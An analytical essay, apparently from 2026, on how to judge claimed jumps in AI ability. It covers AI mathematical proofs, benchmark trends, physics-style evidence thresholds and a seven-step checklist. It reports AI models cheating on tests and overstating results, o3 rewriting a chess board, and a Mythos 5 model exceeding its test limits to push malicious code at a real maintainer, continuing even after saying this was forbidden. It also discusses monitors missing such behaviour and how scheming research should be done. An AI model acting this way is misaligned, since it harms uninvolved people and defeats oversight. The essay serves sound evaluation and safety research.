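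Lean code can still state something other than the theorem a reader expects. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a short piece of code that appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, but a different mistake could make a hard theorem trivial, as happened with the misprinted Erdős problems. Of 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

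The Riemann proof passed a much fuller set of checks within a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four of them:

1. The formal statement was the one already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which experts had vetted.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
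4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The last check matters more than the second because a bug in Lean's *kernel*, the small program that all proofs must pass, would have fooled all the dozens of people who compiled the same code with the same software. Their repeated checks are a little like OPERA repeating its measurement with the same clock. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding kernel bugs during 2026, and that some people worried an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had never seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to, but built a checker with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof. That checker accepted the Riemann proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the main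 theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The theorems are true and AI systems played a large part in proving them, but checking the proofs does not show how large. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge described guiding the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This is strong evidence of what an expert and a model can do together, but weaker evidence of what the model can do alone.

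A proof also doesn't show how often the system fails. OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten problems it solved in August, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. In a post quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had tried other major problems without success. The success rate is therefore unknown, though this does not cast doubt on the ten proofs.

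The Unique Games proof suggests that the models were not recombining what people had already written. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reported the first reactions of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. She found the paper containing the proof almost impossible to read without AI help, but recognised that its central construction was new, "some alien craziness" unlike the codes researchers in the field had been using.

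### Large rises and the points in between

The *Remote Labor Index* gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as redesigning a ring or animating an advertisement, and human judges decide whether the result is at least as good as a paid professional's. The share of projects that pass has risen from 2.5 percent to 41.3 percent in about a year. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* supplies the middle of this table, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is the source for the last two rows:

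| Model | Projects that passed | Set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | Original |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | Claude Cowork |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Stronger agent software, $50 per project |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | The same, $50 per project |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | The same, $150 per project |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | About 21% | Anthropic's comparison |
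| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | Anthropic's comparison, high effort |

Some of the early rise came from changes to the test setup. The testers gave the newer models better software, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved one or the money ran out. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is fairer because both had this help. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but it also cost more per token.

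Cheaper, automated grading would have produced a false jump. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on older models, which together had passed 3.3 percent of projects. The judge then passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9 percent of projects, whereas human judges had passed it on 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was malformed. To catch this, a judge has to open the file in the right program, which current agents do badly.

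The rise to 41.3 percent fits fast exponential growth without any break. At a constant rate of growth between the first and last rows, the pass rate would have doubled about every three months and reached roughly 15 percent after eight months. Fable 5 scored 15.8 percent a little under eight months after the launch. This is a weak test, because it relies on one point in the middle and the set-ups differ. Somebody who saw only Anthropic's November table would have seen the score double from one model to the next.

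FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, has a similar history. The best models solved under 2 percent of the problems at its launch in November 2024, about 40 percent in December 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Percentages compress differences near 0 and 100, so the odds of solving a problem are a fairer measure. These odds grew by about 30 percent a month in the first period and 40 percent a month in the second, so progress sped up, but not dramatically. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the new OpenAI model scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier, which is too close to the maximum for the benchmark to measure the next improvement.

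OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, so contamination was once a reasonable worry. The proofs of open problems make it much less likely that leaked answers explain the rise.

### Task lengths and a combined index

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tries to put progress on a single scale by using the time that tasks take skilled people. It fits a curve of roughly this form to a model's results:

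P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs and β sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks. The *time horizon* *h* is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs that the doubling time had been nearer four months since 2024. Over a year, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 3.3, and a four-month doubling time multiplies it by 8.

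The method works only where longer tasks are harder for the model. That holds fairly well for software but not for the Remote Labor Index, where the Center for AI Safety found that pass rates stayed flat or rose slightly on tasks that had taken professionals longer. Models could finish in minutes digital art that takes a professional hours, but could still fail to transcribe a piece of music. Counting runs where the model cheated as successes would also overstate the horizon. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment.

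The *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines scores from many benchmarks, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's analysis at the end of 2025 found that the frontier's rate of progress nearly doubled around April 2024, to about 15 points a year. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched 13 months after GPT-5, so the rate between those two models was again about 15 points a year.

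These two measures suggest that progress accelerated in 2024 and stayed fast and fairly steady afterwards. They may be slow to show a newer change, though, because an index built from benchmarks becomes less sensitive as models approach perfect scores.

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a model can explore and solve unfamiliar environments. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called this a significant step change in a statement on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. MindStudio, a software company, objected that OpenAI's chart compared Astra with older models that had run under less favourable conditions. Running the older models in Astra's set-up would show how much of the gap comes from the model itself. On a test of ordinary computer use, OpenAI reported a much smaller gain over its previous model, from 65.7 to 72.6 percent,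 although Astra took only about half as long.

### What outsiders see between releases

People outside a company see its progress only when it publishes something. If the company's best internal model improves at a constant rate, the step that outsiders see is

step = monthly progress × (months between releases + age of the old model at its release − age of the new model at its release)

Suppose a company's models improve by two points a month, and it releases two of them six months apart. If it releases both models equally long after finishing them, the public sees a step of 12 points. If it releases the first six months after finishing it and the second after only two, the step is 20 points. If the delay instead grows from two months to six, the step is only 4 points, and commentators may announce that progress has stalled, even though the rate of improvement is the same in all three cases.

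Delays of this kind were common in 2026. An internal model disproved the unit distance conjecture, and OpenAI used an unreleased version of Astra on its ten problems a month before the launch. The Unique Games paper's file name is dated 23 September, 13 days before publication. Other papers in the same release are dated as late as 5 October, so outsiders received nearly two weeks of results in one day.

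Rivalry also causes results to appear close together. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reported that three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone of their own because they had heard rumours of an AI proof. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had held back a result until Lean could verify it. On 20 November, the same day as the Riemann proof, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

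Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of Valiant's conjecture. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the conjecture concerns how large a circuit of additions and multiplications must be to compute a certain function of an *n* × *n* grid of numbers. Anthropic proved that the size must grow at least as fast as exp(*c* log^(4/3) *n*) for some constant *c*, and OpenAI proved the same with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The different exponents suggest different proofs, which makes it unlikely that the ability was a fluke of one company's model. The two companies are unlikely to have finished on the same day by coincidence, so probably at least one already had its proof and published when it did because of the other.

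Still, delays of a few weeks cannot explain how AI went from no major result in April to the Riemann hypothesis in November. A better explanation is that success on a famous problem is judged like exact-match scoring, with no credit for getting close. The hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. Mathematicians had long known that the zeros lie less than 1/2 away from it, but could not prove any smaller fixed limit. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) mentions that AI had already brought the limit down to 3/8 before Alpöge's announcement. Going from 3/8 to zero was a huge step, but anyone tracking the limit would have had a warning before the full proof.

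### Almost everyone expected too little

At a dinner the night before the announcement, someone asked Aaronson whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away. He said that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have strong records on other subjects, did worst along with the general public. AI experts were closer but still expected too little, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies passed that in July, at $100 billion. Todd had been more optimistic than most but still predicted a score of only 32 percent on the FrontierMath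 benchmark by the end of the year.

These misses are correlated. If models improve faster than people expect, forecasts of test scores and revenue will all be too low, so a long list of misses is closer to one large error than to many separate ones. Forecasts can also miss badly without any break in the trend. A forecaster who assumed that task lengths would double every seven months, when they were doubling every four, would underestimate them by a factor of nearly four after 18 months.

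Written forecasts at least make the error visible. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic would be when AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. He complains that some critics now respond to each such advance by saying nobody ever doubted AI could do it, then name something else it has yet to do.

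### Weak research and unfinished work

Epoch AI's own tests produced less impressive results. In October 2026, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2 percent. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

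Epoch AI also tests models on tasks from its staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round, with an average of 65 percent of the marks. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models had met the standard for employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempt and choose their own output over better work by people.

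A model can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis and still fail at office work, probably partly because a proof can be checked. A system can make thousands of attempts at a proof and keep the one that passes. A research plan has no such checker, so a model that overrates its own drafts has little to guide it toward better ones. Hong and colleagues make the related point that benchmarks often cover only tasks that are easy to grade.

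But the finding that none met the standard also rests on an all-or-nothing score. In November Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent of the marks but passed no tasks. Its average was 17 points higher than its predecessor's in October, if the two rounds are comparable. If a task has ten independent requirements, a model that meets each one 65 percent of the time will meet all ten about 1 percent of the time. A model that meets each one 82 percent of the time will meet all ten about 14 percent of the time, and at 95 percent this rises to about 60 percent. If the actual requirements are independent in this way, the pass rate could rise steeply after staying near zero for a long time, but it may stay low for longer if the failures share a cause, such as poor judgement about what matters.

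The ordinary explanation for many of the apparent jumps since 2025 is that progress was fast all along and outsiders saw it only at intervals, often through tests that gave no credit for nearly correct answers. This explanation is not reassuring, because steady progress can still be too fast for safeguards to keep up. If an ability works once in a hundred attempts and its success rate doubles every three months, it will work about one time in six after a year. If a company starts building a safeguard when the success rate reaches 10 percent and needs six months to finish, the rate will be 40 percent by the time the safeguard is ready.

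## Standards of evidence for a claimed jump in ability

A developer who waits for certainty may start on a safeguard too late, but one who reacts to every steep graph will spend much of their time on flukes and faulty tests. Physicists and astronomers have a similar problem with surprising observations, and some have tried to decide in advance how much evidence a claim needs.

### Graded scales in physics and astronomy

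Lyons suggested a threshold for each of 14 searches. The suggestions took account of how surprising a discovery would be, how much it would matter, how many places physicists were searching, and whether systematic error was likely. Six of them show the range:

| Search | Surprising? | Places searched | Systematic error likely? | Suggested sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarks produced singly | No | One | No | 3 |
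| A deviation in the muon's magnetism | Yes | One | Yes | 4 |
| Higgs boson | Medium | A range of masses | Medium | 5 |
| Gravitational waves | No | Enormous number | Yes | 7 |
| Supersymmetric partners of known particles | Yes | Very large number | Yes | 7 |
| Neutrinos faster than light | Enormously | One | Yes | More than 8 |

Einstein's theory predicts gravitational waves, so few physicists would have been surprised by their detection. Lyons still suggested requiring seven sigma to claim a detection, because the waves could arrive at any time, last for any length of time and have a wide range of frequencies.

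Later results show how hard it is to choose a significance threshold. When physicists detected the first gravitational wave in 2015, they could say only that its significance was above 5.1 sigma. The signal was real, and two detectors 3,000 km apart had recorded the same pattern. In 2021 the muon's measured magnetism differed from the predicted value by 4.2 sigma, enough for a discovery under Lyons's suggestion. By 2025 theorists had adopted a new calculation of the prediction, which removed most of the gap.

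Lyons also gave an example in which any fixed threshold misleads. Suppose background noise should produce one event and a new particle would raise that to ten. If ten events turn up, the excess is 5.2 sigma, and the data are more than a million times as likely with the particle as without it. If the experiment runs ten times as long, the two predictions become 10 and 100. If 31 events then turn up, the excess is 5.3 sigma, but the data are about 100 million times as likely under background alone, because 31 is so far below 100.

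Large benchmarks can mislead in the same way. On 10,000 questions, a rise from 20 to 23 percent exceeds five sigma. But if the claim is that a model has mastered the task and should score about 80 percent, a score of 23 percent is strong evidence against it.

Lyons passed on Robert Cousins's suggestion for results in which systematic error dominates: physicists should calculate how much larger that error would have to be to bring the result down to five sigma, then judge whether an error of that size is plausible. OPERA's first result would have dropped from six sigma to five if the systematic error had been 10 nanoseconds instead of 7.4.

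Astronomers who look for life have a scale that uses no sigma at all. James Green, then NASA's chief scientist, and colleagues proposed the Confidence of Life Detection scale in 2021. It has seven levels:

1. Researchers detect a possible sign of life.
2. They rule out contamination.
3. They show that life could produce the signal in that environment.
4. They rule out every known lifeless source of it there.
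5. They find a second, independent sign of life.
6. New observations rule out the other explanations that people proposed after the announcement.
7. Independent observations find something that the researchers predicted life would do there.

Each level requires a different kind of evidence, so repeating one measurement can't move a claim up the scale. The scale's weak point is the word "known" in level four. As Vickers and colleagues argued about such claims, ruling out the known explanations means little if few people have looked for others. The fixed order can also be awkward, because a second sign of life would be valuable even if astronomers had not finished checking possible non-biological sources of the first.

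The Rio scale, which Iván Almár and Jill Tarter proposed in 2000, rates possible signals from other civilisations from 0 to 10 by multiplying a score for the signal's consequences by a number between 0 and 1 for its credibility. The public can use the rating to judge roughly how much attention a report deserves, but not why. A well-confirmed signal of little consequence (2 × 1) gets the same rating as a momentous but doubtful one (10 × 0.2), even though the first warrants a short news item and the second an urgent check.

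### A sequence of checks

For claims about AI, the life-detection scale is the best model of the three, because most false jumps come from faults that a higher sigma would not remove. AI researchers are also better placed than astronomers, since they can usually run the same model again. The checks below go roughly from cheap to expensive:

| Check | Error it catches | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the transcripts and test the answer checker | Cheating, wrong answer keys, answers cut short | Reading time |
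| 2. Test for contamination | Memorised answers | New questions that must stay private |
| 3. Re-score with a metric fixed beforehand | Jumps that the scoring rule creates | Little, if the outputs still exist |
| 4. Enlarge the test | Luck in the choice of questions, and low scores that look like zero | More questions and more computation |
| 5. Add model sizes or seeds | Luck in training, and gaps between sizes | Whole training runs |
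| 6. Have another team repeat the test with its own equipment | Faults in the first team's tasks, software or checker | Access, security and time |
| 7. Predict the next model's score | Explanations that fit only in hindsight | Months of waiting |

The order also matters because a fault early in the list makes the later checks unreliable. For example, if the checker is faulty, a larger test gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value.

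In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that models had cheated in all of its tests of cybersecurity ability, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. It also found that the limit on how much computation a model may use in a test affects how capable the model seems and how fast the most advanced models appear to improve. A tester therefore needs to read the *transcripts* (the full records of what a model wrote and did during a test) of failures as well as successes. A tester who read only the successes could discount those achieved by cheating but would miss the models that failed because they reached the computation limit.

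Some bodies of evidence are too large for people to read in full. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how AI agents searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. They found three incidents, but the search left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple filter picked out 9.2 million of them, or 2 percent, and Claude reviewed those and found no further incidents as serious as the first four.

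Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions private from the start to catch contamination. This also helps when developers try many training methods and keep those that raise the score on a popular benchmark, because their methods come to suit that benchmark even if no question ever leaks. A search of the training data for copied questions would find nothing, but the model would do worse on new questions.

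Bean and colleagues found that 81 percent of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact match as a metric, and 41 percent used no other metric, so re-scoring with a different one is often worthwhile. Researchers have to choose the new metric before they see the results, because someone who tries ten metrics can probably find one that shows a jump and another that shows a smooth curve.

A larger test reduces chance error but doesn't fix the problem of drawing questions from a poor source. Bean and colleagues give the example of an exam that bans calculators, whose writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A thousand more questions from such exams would not show how well a model calculates with awkward numbers.

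The sixth check is most useful when the second team shares as little as possible with the first. An outside team that borrows a developer's tasks, software and answer checker will probably reproduce the developer's mistakes. OPERA reproduced its own error in this way when it repeated its measurement with the same clock.

### One claim, seven checks

Suppose a developer reports that its new model completes 30 of 100 cybersecurity tasks, while the previous, smaller model completed 4. Each task has ten stages, which the model must finish in order. These figures are hypothetical.

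| Check | What the testers did or found | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | | 4% | 30% |
| 1. Transcripts | The new model had copied 6 answers from a file. The old one finished 4 more tasks with a higher token limit | 8% | 24% |
| 2. Contamination | 30 tasks had published solutions, so testers counted only the other 70 | 7% | 16% |
| 3. Metric | They counted the share of attempted stages completed | 77% | 83% |
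| 4. Larger test | They wrote 400 new tasks | 7% | 15.5% |
| 5. Seeds | They trained five more models of the old size | 5–9% for four, 14% for one | Not repeated |
| 6. Second team | It used 150 tasks of its own | 6% | 14% |

The first two checks, which might take a few days, reduced the gap from 26 points to 9. The fifth could cost more than the others combined.

The remaining improvement is real. The difference was only 1.6 sigma on the 70 uncontaminated tasks, but it was 3.8 sigma on 400 new tasks, and the second team found about the same gap. The improvement was gradual, however. Suppose two still smaller models completed 59 and 69 percent of the stages they attempted. The completion rate per stage then rises steadily across the four models, from 59 to 69, 77 and 83 percent. The number of completed tasks rises steeply because each task requires ten successes in a row.

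Among the extra seeds, one model of the old size completed 14 percent of the tasks, nearly as many as the new model. This is more worrying than the original claim because it means a model of that size could already have the ability.

For the last check, the developer uses the formula for exact match. The negative logarithm of the stage success rate has fallen by about 30 percent with each increase in model size. If that continues, the next model will complete 88 percent of stages and 27 percent of tasks. With 400 tasks, chance in the selection of questions could move the task score by about four points either way, and chance variation in training could move it further. A score of 60 percent would be good evidence of a real break in the trend. A score near 27 percent would support the steady account much better than any curve the developer could fit after seeing the result.

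### Apes, anecdotes and scheming

Reports that a model has begun to deceive or resist its developers are harder to check, because researchers must show what the model tends to do as well as what it can do. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared attempts to teach language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s with research on AI *scheming*, meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend.

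A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Her trainers took this as a new phrase, though she could have been naming two things she saw. They wrote down the most impressive examples and did not work out how often such pairs would occur by chance. Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, instead recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim. The recordings showed that Nim's trainers had been prompting him without realising it. His longest sentence had 16 signs, nearly all repeats of "give", "orange", "eat" and "me", and an animal that kept signing until food arrived would produce much the same thing.

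Summerfield and colleagues saw four similar weaknesses in studies of scheming:

- **Anecdotes.** According to a well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out robots, and lied to the worker about being blind. People who retell it often omit that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the web browser.
- **Missing controls.** In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. The researchers presented this as a warning that models might hide their abilities, but it could also show only that models follow instructions.
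- **Unclear theory.** A model that receives orders both to finish a set of problems and to shut down may waver between them. Researchers may then report that it resisted shutdown.
- **Exaggerated language.** Papers describe models as "pretending" or "willing" without evidence that these words fit.

They proposed a simple control for the third weakness. A researcher could tell a model to recommend one dessert and then tell it that another is better. If the model wavers between desserts as often as it wavers between working and shutting down, the result is alarming only because of the story around it.

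Summerfield and colleagues asked for better experiments because they took the risk of scheming seriously. They did not conclude that future models were unlikely to scheme, and they accepted some of the findings, including that OpenAI's o3 model tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of its games against a strong chess program.

One of the researchers whose work they criticised agreed with much of this, but replied that the need for controls depends on the question. Controls are essential for estimating how often a model will misbehave. A single example can show that a model is capable of a complicated plan, provided chance could not have produced it. A single violation also refutes the claim that a model always follows its rules. The researcher also defended words such as "believe", partly because they make papers easier to understand. Another researcher added that the definition of deception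 depends on such words, since deceiving people means trying to make them believe something the deceiver does not.

These replies are right about existence claims, and *Lessons from a Chimp* is right about claims of frequency. A claimed jump usually involves both kinds of claim, that a new model can do something and that older models could not. One transcript may establish the first, but the second requires running the same test on the older models.

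Too much caution has also misled researchers who study animal minds. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are* describes how many twentieth-century scientists denied that animals had complex minds, for fear of treating them like people. Researchers later found sophisticated thinking in apes, crows and octopuses. A control also protects against this mistake, because its result can count for or against a claimed ability.

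UK AISI, where Summerfield's team worked, has since tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research and found no confirmed case (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). Publishing less dramatic results like this makes it easier to judge the alarming ones, much as Terrace's complete recordings put Nim's best sentences in context.

### Replaying an incident

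In July 2026 UK AISI had to explain an alarming incident from its cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access during the tests. In the worst run, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond what the test allowed and affected real people or organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

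In its written reasoning, the model had described the people it targeted as simulated characters. If it attacked only because of that mistake, correcting the mistake should stop the attack. If the mistake was not the cause, correcting it should make little difference. As with the colours of Boyajian's Star, the two explanations predict different results.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in a simulation with no internet access. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then recorded whether the model continued, and separately asked it about the maintainer and the rules.

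After about four additions, the model began saying more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. It still continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions.

When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, the model stopped in 22 of 25 runs. Additions to the summary could therefore affect what the model did, although information about the victim had not. This is strong evidence that the attack was not an honest mistake. The three runs in which the model ignored the instruction are worrying for a different reason.

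The replay was itself a simulation, and the model may have responded to signs of that. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it so often stated that the setting was simulated. The wording of the question also affected the results. Six of the seven models often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people, but when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap between answers and behaviour in just three. They suggested that the model's safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but did not test this.

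Mythos 5 also often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the software project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. This was a simple error of reasoning, since a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore about one, so the file should not have changed the odds.

Such reasoning can defeat the first check in the sequence. In its own earlier incidents, Anthropic found that an automated monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Anyone reading a transcript should therefore check the model's actions against the rules of the test before considering its reasons.

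### Acting on a claim that is probably false

UK AISI acted before it had an explanation. It detected the incident on 28 July, described its security changes on 1 October and published the replay on 23 October. It was right not to wait, because a precaution can be worthwhile long before anyone has good reason to believe the claim that prompted it.

Suppose a claim has probability *p* of being true, that ignoring it if it is true would cause a loss *L*, and that a precaution which prevents the loss costs *C*. The precaution pays on average when

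*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a claim has a 5 percent probability (*p*) of being true, and a precaution that costs 2 (*C*) would prevent a loss of 100 (*L*) if it is. The expected loss without the precaution is 5, so the precaution is worth taking even though the claim is probably false. It is worth taking whenever *p* exceeds *C*/*L*, which is 2 percent here and would be 30 percent if the precaution cost 30. A developer can therefore take a low-cost step on the first day, such as disconnecting a test from the internet, and postpone a high-cost one, such as cancelling a release, until the checks have raised or lowered *p*.

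If 100 claims like this one arrive, about five will be true. Taking the precaution every time costs 200 and prevents losses of 500, so the policy is worthwhile despite 95 false alarms. But after dozens of false alarms, people may stop taking new claims seriously. If they carry out the precaution so carelessly that it costs the same but prevents only 40 percent of the loss, the benefit falls to 200 and the policy only breaks even.

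Quick checks can reduce this burden. Suppose reading the transcripts costs 0.2 per claim, dismisses 90 percent of the false claims and wrongly dismisses 10 percent of the true ones. For 100 claims, the costs are:

| | Precaution every time | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 0 | 20 |
| Precautions | 200 | 28 |
| Losses from true claims wrongly dismissed | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 200 | 98 |

Checking the claim before taking the precaution halves the total cost, as long as the loss will not happen during the check. If the loss might happen during the check, the developer should take the precaution first and lift it if the claim fails.

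The formula is easy to abuse because nobody can measure *L* for a disaster that has never happened. With *L* at 100,000, a probability of only 0.01 percent would justify the same precaution, so anyone who imagines a large enough disaster can justify almost any precaution. The calculation should also include the risks of the precaution itself. Delaying a model that finds software flaws, for example, could leave defenders without a tool they need. The formula is most useful for small steps that a developer can reverse, since a wrong guess about *L* then does little damage.

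### Announcing an unresolved finding

A developer that takes a precaution will often have to explain it before the checks are complete. UK AISI published its first account of the July incident a week after detecting it. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes UK AISI's statement that it could not yet be certain when the model "understood it was taking real world action", or how far the model believed the scenario was fictional. UK AISI was sure only that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new". The replay later addressed part of this uncertainty, and UK AISI did not have to withdraw its first account.

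Anthropic reported three break-ins on 30 July after a quick search and later had to add a fourth. An early count should therefore come with a description of the search, so that readers know the count may rise.

Lyons (2014), in *Statistical Issues in Searches for New Physics*, advised physicists to remind press officers that a tiny p-value does not make a new theory almost certain. Similarly, if a jump in ability this large would occur by chance once in 1,000 tests, that does not make the new ability 99.9 percent certain.

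Lyons also considered dropping the discovery threshold and just reporting the p-values, which would make the difference between 4.9 and 5.0 sigma less important. Physicists might not accept this, because people want to know whether something is a discovery. A developer could meet that demand by listing which of the seven checks the claim has passed, which it has failed and which nobody has done. After the first two checks in the invented example, the announcement could say that the new model completed 16 percent of the uncontaminated tasks and the old one 7 percent, that the difference could still be luck, and that a test on 400 new tasks would settle the question by a stated date.
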